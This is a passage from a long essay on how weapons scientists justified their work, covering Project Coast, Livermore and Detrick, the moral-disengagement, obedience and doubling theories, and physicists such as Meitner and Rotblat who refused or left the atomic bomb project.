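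Basson next asked the High Court to stop the proceedings permanently. Venter reports in *Gauteng High Court denies Dr Basson's request to halt disciplinary proceedings* that Basson complained of the long delay, and argued that the case involved no patients and that he had acted on orders as a soldier, not as a doctor. That argument is hard to reconcile with how the Defence Force set up Project Coast. It ran the program through its medical service, under the surgeon general, and chose a doctor to lead it. Ken Alibek, by contrast, thought that being a physician made his own work morally worse.

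The court refused Basson's request and left the decision to the council. Medical Brief's *SAMA calls for expulsion of Wouter Basson from register* describes the South African Medical Association's continuing campaign to have him struck off. The Southern Africa Litigation Centre's *SALC condemns platforming of “Dr Death” and Project Coast abuses*, published in September 2026, objects to a decision to give him a public platform. Basson is in his seventies, and the council can now return to the question of his penalty, more than a decade after the guilty finding.

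## Studies of American weapons laboratories from the inside

Most of the people Hugh Gusterson met at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in the late 1980s were at ease with designing nuclear weapons. Unlike the Project Coast witnesses, who had to explain a disgraced program that had ended, they were still doing the work, and they were explaining themselves to a neighbor rather than a court or commission.

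Gusterson, an English anthropologist, had been an anti-nuclear activist in San Francisco. According to MIT News' *Anthropologist explores weapons-science culture*, his views began to soften when he debated a Livermore scientist at a high school and saw how passionately the man believed in his work. In 1987, as a graduate student, Gusterson moved to Livermore, California. He told the physician and antinuclear campaigner Helen Caldicott in a 2008 interview that over two years he lived in three different houses with people from the laboratory, went to church every Sunday, and joined the laboratory's singles' group and its basketball and baseball teams. He drew on this research for his 1996 book, *Nuclear Rites*.

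This method can reveal things nobody would put in a petition or a memoir, such as which words and meetings people avoid. But Gusterson had no security clearance, so he could not watch people design a weapon and knew about that work only from what they chose to tell him.

### Churchgoers and liberals

Gusterson met Democrats as well as Republicans, though he had expected to find Reagan Republicans. Some had protested against the Vietnam War or worked for civil rights. Nearly all the scientists at Project Coast had sympathized with the government, but political loyalty cannot explain why the American scientists made bombs.

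About three-quarters of the people Gusterson interviewed were active Christians, mostly Catholics, Methodists, Episcopalians and Lutherans. MIT News overstated this as three-quarters of the weapons scientists. Gusterson met some of his neighbors by going to church, so his sample may well include too many churchgoers. Still, he found many religious people who saw little conflict between their faith and their work. A few evangelicals thought that designing the weapons was part of God's plan for the end of the world.

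Some Christians suffered when churches attacked the laboratory in the 1980s. MIT News describes the critics as local churches, but Yee (1998), in a review of *Nuclear Rites*, notes that churches in Livermore took a very different position from their national organizations. If both are right, a scientist could hear criticism from churches outside Livermore and still worship among sympathetic neighbors.

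Scientists also liked having good funding, no grant proposals to write and no fight for tenure. Gusterson quotes Donald King, an administrator who quit and joined the antinuclear movement, in a passage reproduced by the Los Alamos Study Group, a disarmament organization. King thought most employees had come because they needed work and the pay was good, and had never thought much about the morality of it. He had reason to think poorly of his former colleagues, but recruits to other secret programs gave similar accounts of themselves.

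### Clearance, home life and tests

Access to secret weapons data required a Q clearance, granted after a background investigation. A reviewer in Inference recalls that by 1957 nobody could work in a technical division at Los Alamos without one. Debra Rosenthal, who interviewed staff at Los Alamos and at Sandia, the engineering laboratory in New Mexico, found that new employees usually received theirs within six months. In extracts from her 1990 book, included in LASG's *Working with Secrets*, she describes rules so fussy that it was an infraction to close a safe and leave the dial on the last number of the combination. At Sandia, people lost their jobs after three infractions.

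Gusterson called the practice of secrecy "an anvil on which the identity of new weapons scientists" took shape. He found that the laboratory enforced its secrecy rules unevenly, but that the rules still made recruits feel like members of a privileged group, loyal to one another and somewhat cut off from everyone else. Recruits also learned to monitor their own behavior. According to MIT Technology Review's *Inside the Bomb Factory* (1997), a review of the book, some avoided activities that might look suspect, such as peace activists' meetings.

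Secrecy also kept scientists from talking about their work with their spouses. Wives called themselves "science widows" when their husbands worked long hours before a test, and one woman learned what her husband's project was only when she sat in on his interview with Gusterson. Spouses might have asked the simple questions about purpose that colleagues no longer asked, but they could hardly do so without knowing what the work was.

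Leaving was also difficult because scientists could not list classified projects on a public résumé, and other researchers gradually lost sight of them. "The longer you stay in weapons work, the harder it is to leave," one man told Rosenthal. Sergei Popov said much the same about the Soviet biological program, but he also had to fear the KGB.

The main event in a designer's career was a nuclear test. Until the United States stopped testing in 1992, designers competed to get their ideas past review committees and onto a short list of scheduled explosions. By the late 1980s there were about eighteen tests a year, and each could cost as much as $50 million. Designers worked 70 or 80 hours a week as a test approached, and some slept on cots in their offices. Gusterson writes in his Institute for Advanced Study essay *How Do You Know a Nuclear Weapon Works* that at Livermore "people were tested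 as much as weapons". An apprentice became a full designer by getting a test of their own.

He thought that scientists drew a moral lesson from tests as well as a technical one. Each time a team overcame the obstacles and the explosion went as planned, its members became more confident that competent people could control nuclear weapons. They extended this confidence to the military and political system that would decide whether to use the weapons, although a successful test was not evidence about that system.

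The laboratory's vocabulary helped too. Designers called the thing in the test shaft a device, never a bomb, and said that a nuclear explosion carbonized people, not that it incinerated them. They also used many birth metaphors, and Gusterson wondered whether these were a form of denial. The scientists answered that people use such metaphors for any creative work, which seems fair. The lack of words for death is better evidence of denial, because most of the people he interviewed mentioned only in passing what their bombs could do to human beings.

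An anthropologist who lives among weapons scientists can notice what they leave unsaid. One interviewee's account suggests how much these silences mattered. The man had once watched an aboveground explosion, crouching in terror, and had wet himself. He could discuss weapons in as much technical detail as anyone, but the memory eventually led him to stop working on them. Two others who had seen explosions reacted differently. One called the result spectacular, and the other had misgivings afterward. Underground testing later spared designers the experience, since they saw only needles moving on a screen and, some hours later, a crater.

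### Weapons for never using

One weapons scientist told Gusterson that he could never work on conventional weapons because he considered it immoral. He preferred nuclear weapons because he was convinced that nobody would ever use them. Many of his colleagues shared this belief, which allowed people who had marched against napalm to design warheads that could destroy a city.

The weapons designers' belief that their work helped prevent war rests on respectable reasoning, though the psychiatrist Robert Lifton, a critic of the arms race, called it a form of denial. If two enemies can each destroy the other even after being attacked, neither gains by attacking first. The weapons then deter attack without being fired, provided each side believes the other's would work. On this view, a designer who makes a warhead more reliable is helping to prevent a war, whereas a chemist who improves napalm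 knows that pilots will drop it on people. The record also seemed to support the belief, since by the late 1980s nobody had used a nuclear weapon in war for more than forty years, and the United States and the Soviet Union had not gone to war with each other.

Sakharov, who had designed some of the bombs, was "not at all sure" how much of that peace was due to them. Forty years of peace also cannot prove that the risk was negligible. If the chance of nuclear war had been 1 percent every year, the world would still have had about a two-in-three chance of getting through forty years without one, but only a little better than a one-in-three chance of getting through a hundred. Nobody knows the real figure, but the scientists had evidence for only a few decades, and "never" has to hold for as long as the weapons exist.

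Accidents are one reason to doubt that deterrence will hold. Arrigo (2000), in *The Ethics of Weapons Research for Insiders and Outsiders*, describes how in 1983 a Soviet satellite system mistook sunlight reflected from cloud tops for a missile attack. An officer correctly judged it a false alarm. Livermore's designers could make their own warheads safer, but that would not make Soviet satellites more reliable. Even bombs that were never used in war put people at risk through testing. Arrigo cites an estimate that the aboveground tests in Nevada exposed at least 210,000 American servicemen to radiation.

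Deterrence requires weapons that work and can survive an attack, so it can justify some new designs if the enemy's forces are changing too. But by Gusterson's account, designers cared most about making weapons smaller and lighter and getting more explosive power from less plutonium. After testing stopped, the laboratories proposed a Reliable Replacement Warhead, partly, Gusterson says, to give younger designers something to practice on. Congress canceled the funding.

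The dispute over testing also casts doubt on the claim that scientists did only what deterrence required. In the 1980s the laboratories insisted that nobody could be sure of aging weapons without testing them. Ray Kidder, a veteran Livermore designer, was the only person there who disagreed publicly. In May 1993 the energy secretary, Hazel O'Leary, brought the laboratory directors together with Kidder and two other physicists who favored a test ban. Gusterson interviewed ten of the people present. Their accounts differ, but all ten said the meeting went badly for the directors until one of them offered to keep the weapons reliable without tests if the laboratories kept the same resources. The program that replaced testing started at $4.5 billion a year and later grew to more than $8 billion.

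Better computers and lasers may have sincerely changed some minds. MIT News reported in 1996 that older scientists still believed in testing, while younger ones thought simulation could replace part of it. But the laboratories' judgment of what national security required changed quickly once their funding no longer depended on testing. Other experts had a similar interest in work that would go on indefinitely. According to Matias (2026), the historian Benjamin Wilson's new book, *Strange Stability*, describes a Cold War "doctrine of development without deployment", under which university and think-tank experts gained money and power by advising the government. Wilson studies advisers, not laboratory staff, but his account is another reason to ask who benefits when a weapon is always under development.

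The hardest objection for defenders of deterrence to answer is that there were plans to use the weapons. A threat deters only if the enemy thinks someone may carry it out, so the United States kept war plans and trained crews to follow them. Livermore had designed the neutron bomb, which was meant to kill soldiers with less blast damage to the surrounding area and was therefore easier to imagine using. Some people at Los Alamos and Sandia told Rosenthal that nuclear weapons might be the only protection against a large conventional war. That protection depends on threatening to use them first. A defender can reply that being ready to use the bombs makes it unlikely that anyone will have to. This is consistent, but the designer still relies on other people being willing to do what the designer says will never happen.

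Gusterson found that the scientists had a "stunted imagination about the political context" of their weapons and tended to assume that the world would stay as it was. Most of those he asked did not know that the Non-Proliferation Treaty committed the nuclear powers to negotiate an end to the arms race. One designer told Gusterson he was wrong, so Gusterson mailed him a photocopy of the treaty. Many also took it for granted that Americans could be trusted with nuclear weapons and that most other nations could not, a view that assumes somebody might use them.

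### Doubts at Los Alamos and Sandia

Some of the people Rosenthal interviewed recognized the weakness in their own reasons. In LASG's *Personal Ambivalence*, another set of extracts, an engineer at Los Alamos said she worried at first because her work could kill people. She then reasoned that other countries were racing ahead, that someone had to do the job, and that she would do it properly. "This is a cop-out," she remembered thinking. Asked whether the work conflicted with her Christian principles, she said it did not, but perhaps only because she did not think about them very deeply.

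Others dealt with the question by deciding how far their work was from the bomb. Three people in one small group at Sandia, working on the same experiments, disagreed when Rosenthal interviewed them about how much of their work was for weapons. The technician thought three-quarters of their time went on weapons, a young scientist said about 5 percent, and an older one refused to put a label on basic research. An engineer who simulated bomb components pointed out that most of them were safety mechanisms and said that by telling people this, "I can make other people feel better about it." LASG chose these passages to make a case against the laboratories, so they cannot show how common such doubts were, but the people quoted still worked there and had little to gain by admitting doubts.

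MIT Technology Review mainly criticizes *Nuclear Rites* for treating the designers and their opponents as holding competing versions of the truth and avoiding deciding who is right. This is a reasonable criticism of the book's philosophy, but it matters less to readers who want to know what the scientists believed, since people are unlikely to speak freely to a neighbor who has already condemned them.

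### How biologists defended germ weapons

The American microbiologists who developed germ weapons left their explanations mostly in letters and committee papers. *The Mighty Microbe Can Go to War* (Vogel, 2021), a doctoral dissertation on the American biological program from 1941 to 1969, draws on the files of the National Academy of Sciences, the American Society for Microbiology and several of the scientists. It centers on Ira Baldwin, a soil microbiologist from Wisconsin who was the first scientific director of Camp Detrick and then advised the military for more than twenty years. The files show what colleagues wrote to each other in confidence, but they come mainly from organizers and advisers. The public still cannot see the roughly 6,000 notebooks that Detrick's laboratory staff filled.

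Baldwin held that killing people with germs was morally no different from bombing or shooting them. Supporters of chemical warfare had argued this way for decades, and often claimed that gas or germs were more humane than guns, high explosives or flamethrowers. After the First World War, according to the New York Academy of Sciences, some veterans called gas a "humane weapon" because they thought it had ended the war sooner. General Amos Fries told Congress that the deadlier the weapons, the sooner everyone would stop fighting.

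A weapon can be humane because it causes less suffering, or because it is so terrible that it shortens the war, but the second reason would justify almost anything. The first has some force if germ weapons are compared with burning a city, and a disease that disables soldiers for a few weeks does less harm than a shell. But the program was not limited to such diseases. In 1947 a committee that Baldwin chaired reported that germ weapons could in theory destroy an enemy population by disabling enough of its people or ruining its food supply. In a country at war, with too few doctors and too little food, not all sick civilians would recover. Baldwin's own argument, that germs are no worse than bombs, is easier to defend than the claim that germ weapons are humane, but it works only for someone who already accepts bombing civilians.

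Other biologists called the work defense. During the war Theodor Rosebury, a microbiologist who ran research on airborne infection at Detrick, feared that the Axis powers were preparing germ weapons, and Japan was doing so on a large scale. After the war, Baldwin and others thought that continued research was the best protection against a suspected Soviet program, which did exist. Knowing how an attack might work helps a country prepare for one, but that knowledge does not require a plant that can produce germs by the ton. The program had built such a plant by 1945, and the argument for it was retaliation. Vogel also cites the sociologist Brian Balmer, who found that British germ-weapons scientists used their uncertainty about the Soviets to justify their work, by describing the worst the enemy might be doing.

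Public health was the most natural comparison for people who saw their profession as a war on disease. Commentators so often called the weapons work "public health in reverse" that Vogel describes the phrase as something of a cliché. The phrase describes the ethical problem more than it resolves it, but the two kinds of work shared methods, and Detrick produced things that doctors and laboratories could use. Its staff published papers on treating the diseases they studied, and their equipment for containing germs became one of the program's main legacies. In the 1960s Riley Housewright, Detrick's scientific director, used these publications to defend the laboratory. The benefits were larger than those of the vaccines at Roodeplaat. Some came directly from handling dangerous germs on an unusual scale, but a defensive laboratory could have produced most of them.

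Some scientists declined to argue about ethics, dismissing objections to germ weapons as emotional or not objective, and so unworthy of a scientist. This claim to objectivity was convenient, since scientists were also supposed to be objective when they advised the government on whether the weapons were worth having. But Baldwin's committee, which was meant to judge Detrick's programs, often met at Detrick with the people who ran them, and in practice it lobbied for the programs' budgets.

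### Secrecy, careers and standing

Secrecy kept the Detrick biologists from getting credit for their work. In 1944 plant researchers there learned that a group at the Department of Agriculture had unknowingly repeated some of their results and was about to publish. Detrick's scientists could not warn their rivals because the project was secret. Their advisers used the wartime system of voluntary censorship to delay the other group's paper, which protected the careers of Detrick's scientists and harmed those of the outside researchers.

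When the program became public in 1946, staff hurried to publish, producing 146 papers in two years. Vogel found that these had about a quarter as many pages as the secret wartime reports and included nothing on munitions or production. Secrecy then tightened, and publication fell by more than half over the next two years before recovering in the 1950s. From 1946 to 1971 about 1,200 people had their names on Detrick papers, but nearly half of them appeared only once, and just 21 people had their names on more than half of the papers. In 1965 Detrick officials suggested that staff should value internal reports more, and complained that many scientists counted only work "in journals" as published.

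Nuclear weapons scientists had their own secret journals and conferences. Detrick was too small to have these, so its scientists depended on their standing among other microbiologists, which they kept for a long time. Friends of the program held leading posts in the profession's main society, the American Society for Microbiology, and Housewright was its president in 1966 while running research at Detrick. Livermore's scientists, by contrast, had protesters at the gates, more than a thousand of whom were arrested in 1982.

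The same friends used secrecy against critics, because they could dismiss them as ignorant of the facts. When Rosebury turned against the program after the war, he had to show that everything he said came from published sources and not from his time at Detrick. Baldwin wanted Detrick's scientists to have more freedom to publish, but he also tried to discourage public debate about the weapons because he feared that Congress would impose a secrecy law on microbiology like the one for atomic energy. Critics did not win over enough of the society to add to the pressure against the program until the late 1960s. That pressure ended the program in 1969.

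A dispute in 1952 shows most clearly what these scientists would and would not fight over. Detrick's senior staff were close to resigning because they thought the Army's Chemical Corps was interfering in their research. Baldwin helped them look for university jobs and warned the Army's chief scientist that "to replace them with others equally good will be almost impossible." He was bargaining on their behalf and may have exaggerated, but the general in charge gave way, at least in words, after three leading men had left. The argument that someone else would have done the work was therefore a poor excuse for senior scientists, who were hard to replace, could find good jobs elsewhere, and could win concessions by leaving. The complaints that Vogel quotes from that year are about who should manage the research, not about its purpose.

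## Experiments and theories about people who do harmful work

The Detrick scientists who nearly resigned in 1952 were able to defy their superiors, so obedience alone cannot explain why they did not challenge the purpose of the work. Psychologists and psychiatrists have offered several explanations of how decent people come to do harmful things. Much of the evidence comes from volunteers in laboratory experiments, and the theorists mostly had crimes in mind, above all the Nazi murders. Many weapons scientists deny that they did anything wrong, which makes the theories harder to apply to them.

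### Moral disengagement

Albert Bandura, a psychologist at Stanford, thought that people usually keep to their moral standards because they would reproach themselves if they didn't. Bandura (1999), in *Moral Disengagement in the Perpetration of Inhumanities*, described eight ways in which people avoid the reproach while keeping the standards:

- Moral justification: seeing the harmful act as serving a worthy purpose, such as saving one's country.
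- Euphemistic labeling: giving the act a harmless name.
- Advantageous comparison: setting it beside something worse.
- Displacement of responsibility: treating it as the decision of whoever ordered it.
- Diffusion of responsibility: spreading it over so many people or small tasks that nobody feels responsible.
- Disregard or distortion of consequences: avoiding, playing down or disbelieving evidence of the harm.
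- Dehumanization: thinking of the victims as less than human.
- Attribution of blame: holding the victims, an enemy or circumstances responsible for one's own act.

Most of the mechanisms Bandura described are easy to find in the secret programs. Livermore's designers called their weapons "devices," Ira Baldwin compared germs with bombs, and Wouter Basson, in his remark about gun dealers, put the responsibility on whoever used the poisons. Bandura cites an American arms dealer named Terpil, who said of the uses of his weapons, "I don't ever want to know that." Daan Goosen and his colleagues at Roodeplaat had agreed on much the same policy of not knowing.

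The list fits less well in two places. Few of the scientists described their victims in degrading terms, perhaps because they seldom mentioned victims at all. And the idea that Roodeplaat's animal vaccines made up for its poisons doesn't quite match any of the eight, since anyone making that argument admits the harm and tries to offset it.

Bandura also distinguished duty to one's superiors from accountability for the effects of one's actions. He thought the most effective functionaries take their duty very seriously and feel no accountability. Dividing up the work, as Leslie Groves did through compartmentalization, encourages this attitude because people concentrate on doing their own part well.

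According to Bandura, people disengage gradually and may not notice that they are changing. He quotes a prison guard who strapped down the legs of condemned men at 126 executions. At first the guard thought about it when he got home, but in the end "it was just another job". Sergei Popov gave a very similar description of Soviet biologists becoming involved step by step.

In a 1975 experiment, Bandura and two colleagues let volunteers punish other people's mistakes with electric shocks. No one actually received the shocks. The volunteers chose stronger shocks when a group shared the decision, and when they had heard the other people described as animal-like. Those who made excuses for the punishment were also harsher than those who disapproved of it.

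In 2005, Michael Osofsky, Bandura and Philip Zimbardo tested the idea by giving questionnaires to about 250 staff at three prisons in the American South. Members of the execution teams scored highest on justifying executions, disclaiming responsibility and dehumanizing the prisoners. The staff who comforted the families and the condemned men scored lowest, and guards with no part in executions came in between. Like weapons workers, these staff did lawful work for the state and had to live with it for years.

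The questionnaires can't show whether the work changed people or whether people who already approved of executions were more willing to join the teams. Also, anyone who supports the death penalty after thinking carefully about it will score as disengaged, because they will agree with many of the justifications.

Bandura's theory of moral disengagement has the same difficulty when applied to weapons scientists. In his account, moral justification lets people see themselves as fighting ruthless oppressors, but the refugees who started the race against Hitler really were fighting one. A scientist who gives a moral reason may be disengaged or may simply have a good reason, and we can't tell which from the words alone. We can learn more from what the scientist did once the reason no longer applied. Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos, whereas Popov stayed in his program for more than a decade after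 he began to doubt the American threat.

### Milgram's obedience experiments

Stanley Milgram, a psychologist at Yale, wanted to know how far ordinary people would go in hurting someone on orders. In an experiment reported in *Behavioral Study of Obedience* (1963), he told 40 men, including postal clerks, engineers and laborers, that they were taking part in a study of memory. Each man had to give a "learner" in the next room an electric shock for every wrong answer, raising the voltage each time, in 30 steps from 15 to 450 volts. The learner was an accomplice and the shocks were fake. At 300 volts he pounded on the wall, and after 315 volts he made no sound.

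When a participant balked, the experimenter used up to four fixed replies in order, from "Please continue" to "You have no other choice, you must go on." Fourteen Yale psychology students had guessed that at most 3 in 100 participants would continue to 450 volts. Of the 40 participants, 26 did, and nobody stopped before 300. Many sweated, trembled and stuttered as they went on.

Milgram ran more than twenty versions. Haslam, Loughnan and Perry (2014), in *Meta-Milgram*, combined 21 of them, with 740 participants, and found that 43.6 percent had gone to the end. The share varied enormously with the situation:

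| Situation | Went to 450 volts |
|---|---|
| Learner in the next room, cries audible | 25 of 40 |
| Learner in the same room | 16 of 40 |
| Participant holds the learner's hand on the shock plate | 12 of 40 |
| Learner is the participant's friend or relative | 3 of 20 |
| Two other "teachers" (accomplices) refuse to go on | 4 of 40 |
| Someone else gives the shocks while the participant reads the questions | 37 of 40 |
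| Experimenter leaves the participant to continue alone | 9 of 40 |
| Participant chooses the shock level | 1 of 40 |

Most people in a weapons program are in a position like that of the 37 out of 40 participants in one of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments who kept helping while someone else gave the shocks. They are also much farther from any victim than Milgram's participants, who believed the victim was in the next room. Participants were much more likely to stop when they saw colleagues refuse, which suggests that it mattered when security officers at Los Alamos forbade Joseph Rotblat to discuss why he was leaving.

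These comparisons are rougher than they look in the table, because Milgram ran the versions separately, at different times, mostly with 20 or 40 people in each. In a report by Medical Xpress (2024), the psychologist Tomasz Grzyb raises this problem and describes a single experiment in which his team varied the distances directly. They also found that people obeyed more when the authority was close.

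Jerry Burger of Santa Clara University repeated part of the procedure in 2009. He stopped everyone at 150 volts because most of Milgram's participants who went past that point continued to the end. Seventy percent of Burger's participants were ready to go on, compared with a little over 80 percent in Milgram's closest version. Among those who saw an accomplice refuse, 63 percent were still ready to go on, so a single refusal made little difference. Milgram used two refusers, which may explain why refusal had more effect in his study. If Burger's result is the better guide, Rotblat's example might not have influenced many people even if they had known about it.

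### Did the participants believe it?

Milgram wrote in 1963 that nearly all of his participants had believed the shocks were real. On a scale of pain from 1 to 14, they rated the last ones at 13.42 on average. But in a questionnaire he later sent to participants, reported in his 1974 book *Obedience to Authority*, only a little over half said they had fully believed the learner was getting painful shocks. About a quarter had some doubts but thought the shocks were probably real, and the rest were unsure or thought they were probably or certainly fake. People who went to 450 volts were less likely to say they had fully believed than people who stopped earlier.

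Some of Milgram's subjects may have invented their doubts afterward, because it was more comfortable to believe they had seen through the trick than that they had been willing to torture a stranger. But if even part of the doubt was genuine, Milgram's figures overstate how many people will knowingly hurt someone on orders. A subject who continued because he suspected the shocks were fake was in much the same position as a Livermore designer who was sure nobody would ever use the bomb. Neither thought he was hurting anyone, although the designer was working on a real weapon.

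### Following a cause

Stephen Reicher and Alexander Haslam think participants in Milgram's experiments kept giving shocks because they identified with the experimenter and with science, and believed they were contributing to something worthwhile. They think those who stopped identified more with the learner. For these reasons, they consider "obedience" the wrong word for what Milgram saw.

They tested this with a colleague, Joanne Smith, by asking social psychologists and students to read descriptions of 15 versions of Milgram's experiment and judge whom a participant would identify with. Haslam and colleagues report that more people had obeyed to the end in the versions where the raters expected them to side with the experimenter. This evidence is indirect, because the raters were guessing about people they had never met. Milgram's participants might also have sided with the learner more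 when he sat beside them because they could see him suffer.

Reicher and Haslam also point to the experimenter's replies. The second one, "The experiment requires that you continue," appeals to a shared purpose, and only the fourth is a flat order. In Burger's study, nobody continued after hearing the fourth. But the experimenter used it only on people who had already resisted the other three, so they were the least likely to give in to any reply.

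Their reading still fits the weapons programs better than plain obedience does. Only 9 of 40 participants in Milgram's experiment continued to the highest shock when the experimenter was out of the room, whereas designers at Livermore worked long hours without direct supervision. Most of the scientists at Project Coast sympathized with the government, and Andrei Sakharov thought of himself as a soldier. Lev Landau, who had no such commitment, tried to do as little as he could. Nassir al-Hindawi in Iraq and Yuri Ovchinnikov in the Soviet Union are harder for any theory of obedience to explain, because they proposed weapons that nobody had yet ordered, whereas almost nobody chose the highest shock when Milgram let participants set the level themselves.

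An experimental session is also very different from a career. Milgram's participants faced a stranger's orders with no time to think and nobody to consult, and they could keep their $4.50 whatever they did. A weapons scientist has years to think and many opportunities to stop, although the longer he stays, the more he loses by leaving. Milgram's participants were also visibly torn, whereas most of the people Hugh Gusterson met at Livermore were at ease. The experiments are probably most useful for explaining moments of direct pressure, such as when Hussein Kamal threatened Iraqi engineers with prison. They are much less useful for explaining why someone would work at a weapons laboratory for twenty years.

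### Doubling

In *The Nazi Doctors*, the psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton (1986) tried to explain how people keep up such work for years. He proposed that the doctors who took part in the killing at Auschwitz did it by "doubling", which he defined as "the division of the self into two functioning wholes". A doctor formed an Auschwitz self that could kill, while keeping an earlier self that let him still see himself as a humane physician. Much of this happened outside the doctor's awareness, but Lifton insisted that he remained responsible for it. Lifton also thought that everyone has the capacity for doubling and that it could save lives, as when a soldier or a prisoner at Auschwitz used it to survive.

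Lifton suspected that professionals were especially prone to doubling, and gave the example of a physicist who loves his family, hates violence and makes nuclear weapons. Such a man may develop a "nuclear-weapons self". He knows he is humane in the rest of his life, so he assumes his weapons work is humane too. In *Images of Nuclear War and Human Destruction*, Lifton (1987) applied the idea to nuclear strategists. He thought they kept their consciences but transferred them to the weapons, so that building more became a moral duty. In the same essay he denied that he was equating the strategists with Nazi doctors.

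Lifton developed the comparison with the sociologist Eric Markusen in *The Genocidal Mentality* (1990), which added the idea of "numbing", or ceasing to feel. Kirkus Reviews found the book's psychology revealing but its analogy with the Nazis overblown, despite all the caveats. Hans Bethe also reviewed the book and, according to a summary in OSTI's *The genocidal mentality* (1990), argued that politics mattered more than psychology in weapons work, and that fear of a German atomic bomb and then of a Soviet hydrogen bomb had been decisive. Those fears match Bethe's own reasons for returning to weapons work, but they don't explain why many people at Los Alamos kept working after Germany surrendered.

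The strongest disagreement was about intention. *The Counterculture's New Mind*, in First Things, criticized the book for leaving intention out. It argued that the Nazi doctors took part in a regime's crimes, while the weapons scientists were trying to deter aggression. Lifton answered a similar criticism in a letter to The New York Review of Books in January 1991. He wrote that strategists wanted to prevent war but also held ideas of American superiority and had specific plans for using the weapons, so their intentions were not clear even to themselves. The writer Ian Buruma replied that many Nazi doctors had believed killing Jews was necessary in itself, and that there was no evidence that any nuclear scientist thought that way about Russians.

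Buruma seems right about the difference, and it weakens the analogy a great deal, though Lifton's point about the war plans survives.

Doubling is also very hard to test. If a designer is calm, Lifton can say that the designer's second self is protecting him, and if he is troubled, that the protection is incomplete. The calm at Livermore has simpler explanations. Secrecy rules already kept work and home apart, and a man who believes that his warheads prevent war has no guilt to keep at a distance. Basson's claim that he acted as a soldier and not as a doctor is hardly doubling in Lifton's sense, though it may sound like it, because he made the claim openly to stop a disciplinary hearing.

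Ken Alibek, who for years saw no conflict between his medical oath and his work, is a better candidate for a divided self. But his memoir describes indifference and ambition more than inner division, and he recognized the contradiction himself after he left.

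## People who refused or left, what it cost and what it changed

Participants in Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments could walk out and keep their $4.50 payment, but scientists who refused weapons work or left it faced anything from minor consequences to eleven years in an Iraqi prison. Several have become legends, usually in versions that make their refusals seem simpler than they were.

### Declining the atomic bomb

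Lise Meitner, an Austrian physicist of Jewish descent, fled Berlin for Sweden in 1938 and soon afterward helped explain nuclear fission. During the war, British physicists on their way to the Manhattan Project asked her to join them. She answered, "I will have nothing to do with a bomb," according to her biographer Ruth Lewin Sime, quoted in *In Praise of Those Who Would Not Build the Bomb* (Watkins 2011). Sime attributes the refusal to deep revulsion. Meitner had served as an X-ray technician in the First World War and had seen what weapons did to soldiers on both sides.

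By refusing to join the Manhattan Project, Lise Meitner gave up a chance to leave Sweden, where she had little support, and work among friends. The project went ahead without her and does not seem to have suffered. There is no sign that her refusal had anything to do with her not receiving a Nobel Prize, although popular accounts often mention the two together. NTI's *The Physicist Who Wanted No Part in a Bomb* mentions in consecutive sentences that she refused and that the 1944 prize went to her research partner, Otto Hahn. That prize was for work done before the war.

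She was not the only one to decline. Max Born, a German refugee who taught physics at Edinburgh, wanted the Nazi regime destroyed but detested the idea of doing it by killing civilians, and he turned down the British bomb project. Franco Rasetti, who had worked with Enrico Fermi in Rome, told his old colleagues that he objected to using nuclear research for war, and took a post at Laval University in Quebec. Leon Katz, a Canadian, spent part of the war making the U.S. Navy's big guns more accurate but refused an offer to work on the bomb, so presumably he objected more to the weapon than to the war.

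Nobody in 1941 could be sure that Germany would fail to build a bomb, so Watkins uses hindsight in thinking that the failure proved these people right. Born's reason is stronger than Watkins's defense of it, because Born objected to killing civilians whether or not Germany was close to a bomb.

Some scientists who refused later joined. In 1940 Arthur Compton asked Volney Wilson, a young physicist at Chicago, whether uranium could sustain a chain reaction. According to Schrader (2006), *Obituary of Volney Colvin Wilson*, Wilson reported that it could, but as a pacifist he was revolted by the idea and told Compton he wanted nothing to do with such a project. He went to work on radar, which he considered defensive. By the end of 1941, the course of the war and Compton's urging had persuaded him that he had a duty to help. He designed control systems for the first reactor and moved to Los Alamos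 late in 1944, at about the time Joseph Rotblat was leaving.

### Was Rotblat the only one to leave?

Most of what we know about Rotblat's departure comes from his own account. In a 1989 interview published by the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, he told the historian Martin Sherwin that he had learned in October 1944 from James Chadwick, the head of the British team, that the Germans were not working on a bomb. Sherwin questioned the date because the Alsos mission found its direct evidence later, but Rotblat was certain. Jeremy Bernstein, who exchanged e-mails with Rotblat and wrote about him in The New York Review of Books, connects the news with what Alsos found in Strasbourg, which the Allies took only in late November. Either date is consistent with Rotblat sailing for Britain on Christmas Eve.

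Chadwick did not agree with Rotblat's reasons and warned him that leaving would cause trouble with the Americans. As a member of the British team, Rotblat did not need Oppenheimer's permission, but he did need a release from Captain Peer de Silva, the intelligence officer at Los Alamos. De Silva had a thick dossier on him, which included an allegation that he planned to go back to England, parachute into Soviet-held Poland and hand over the secrets of the bomb.

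Agents had been following Rotblat for months on his visits to a young woman in Santa Fe. He said she was in distress and he was trying to help her. Chadwick knew about the visits, but they still broke a security rule. The agents' dossier listed dates and places for conversations that Rotblat could show had never happened. De Silva conceded that the dossier was worthless but still forbade Rotblat to tell anyone why he was leaving. According to Bernstein, security officials threatened to arrest Rotblat if he did.

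In 1989 Rotblat called the agreed explanation for his leaving, that he was worried about his wife, Tola, in Poland, "partly true". Tola did not survive the war. In *The physicist who fought war and cancer* (2025), Rotblat's biographer Andrew Brown says the circumstances were "far more complicated" than Rotblat's 1985 essay suggested, "but no less noble".

Joseph Rotblat is the only scientist known to have left the Manhattan Project during the war because he no longer thought the bomb was justified. The museum introduces him as the only one to leave for moral reasons, while *Joseph Rotblat, the Bomb and Anomalies from His Archive* wrongly describes him as the only one to walk out at all. Edward Condon left Los Alamos after a month over the secrecy rules. Bernstein is right to say only that Rotblat was the only one "as far as I know", because people left the project constantly and the security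 officers who silenced Rotblat could have silenced others.

It is also unclear how much Rotblat lost by leaving. He wrote that a box containing all his research notes and letters disappeared from a train between Washington and New York and was never found. That is hard to reconcile with the many Los Alamos papers of his that are now in an archive in Cambridge. The spying accusation had more lasting consequences. According to the museum's oral-history site, the United States did not let him back in until 1964.

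Rotblat's career in Britain did not suffer at first. Chadwick saw "very obvious advantages" for British nuclear physics in his return, and Rotblat rebuilt the depleted department at Liverpool. The Royal Society did not elect him until he was 86, but Brown traces this to his later decision to leave nuclear physics for a hospital medical school in London. Around 1949, Chadwick had told him that he was close to election but would never get it if he made that move.

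### Kapitsa's quarrel with Beria

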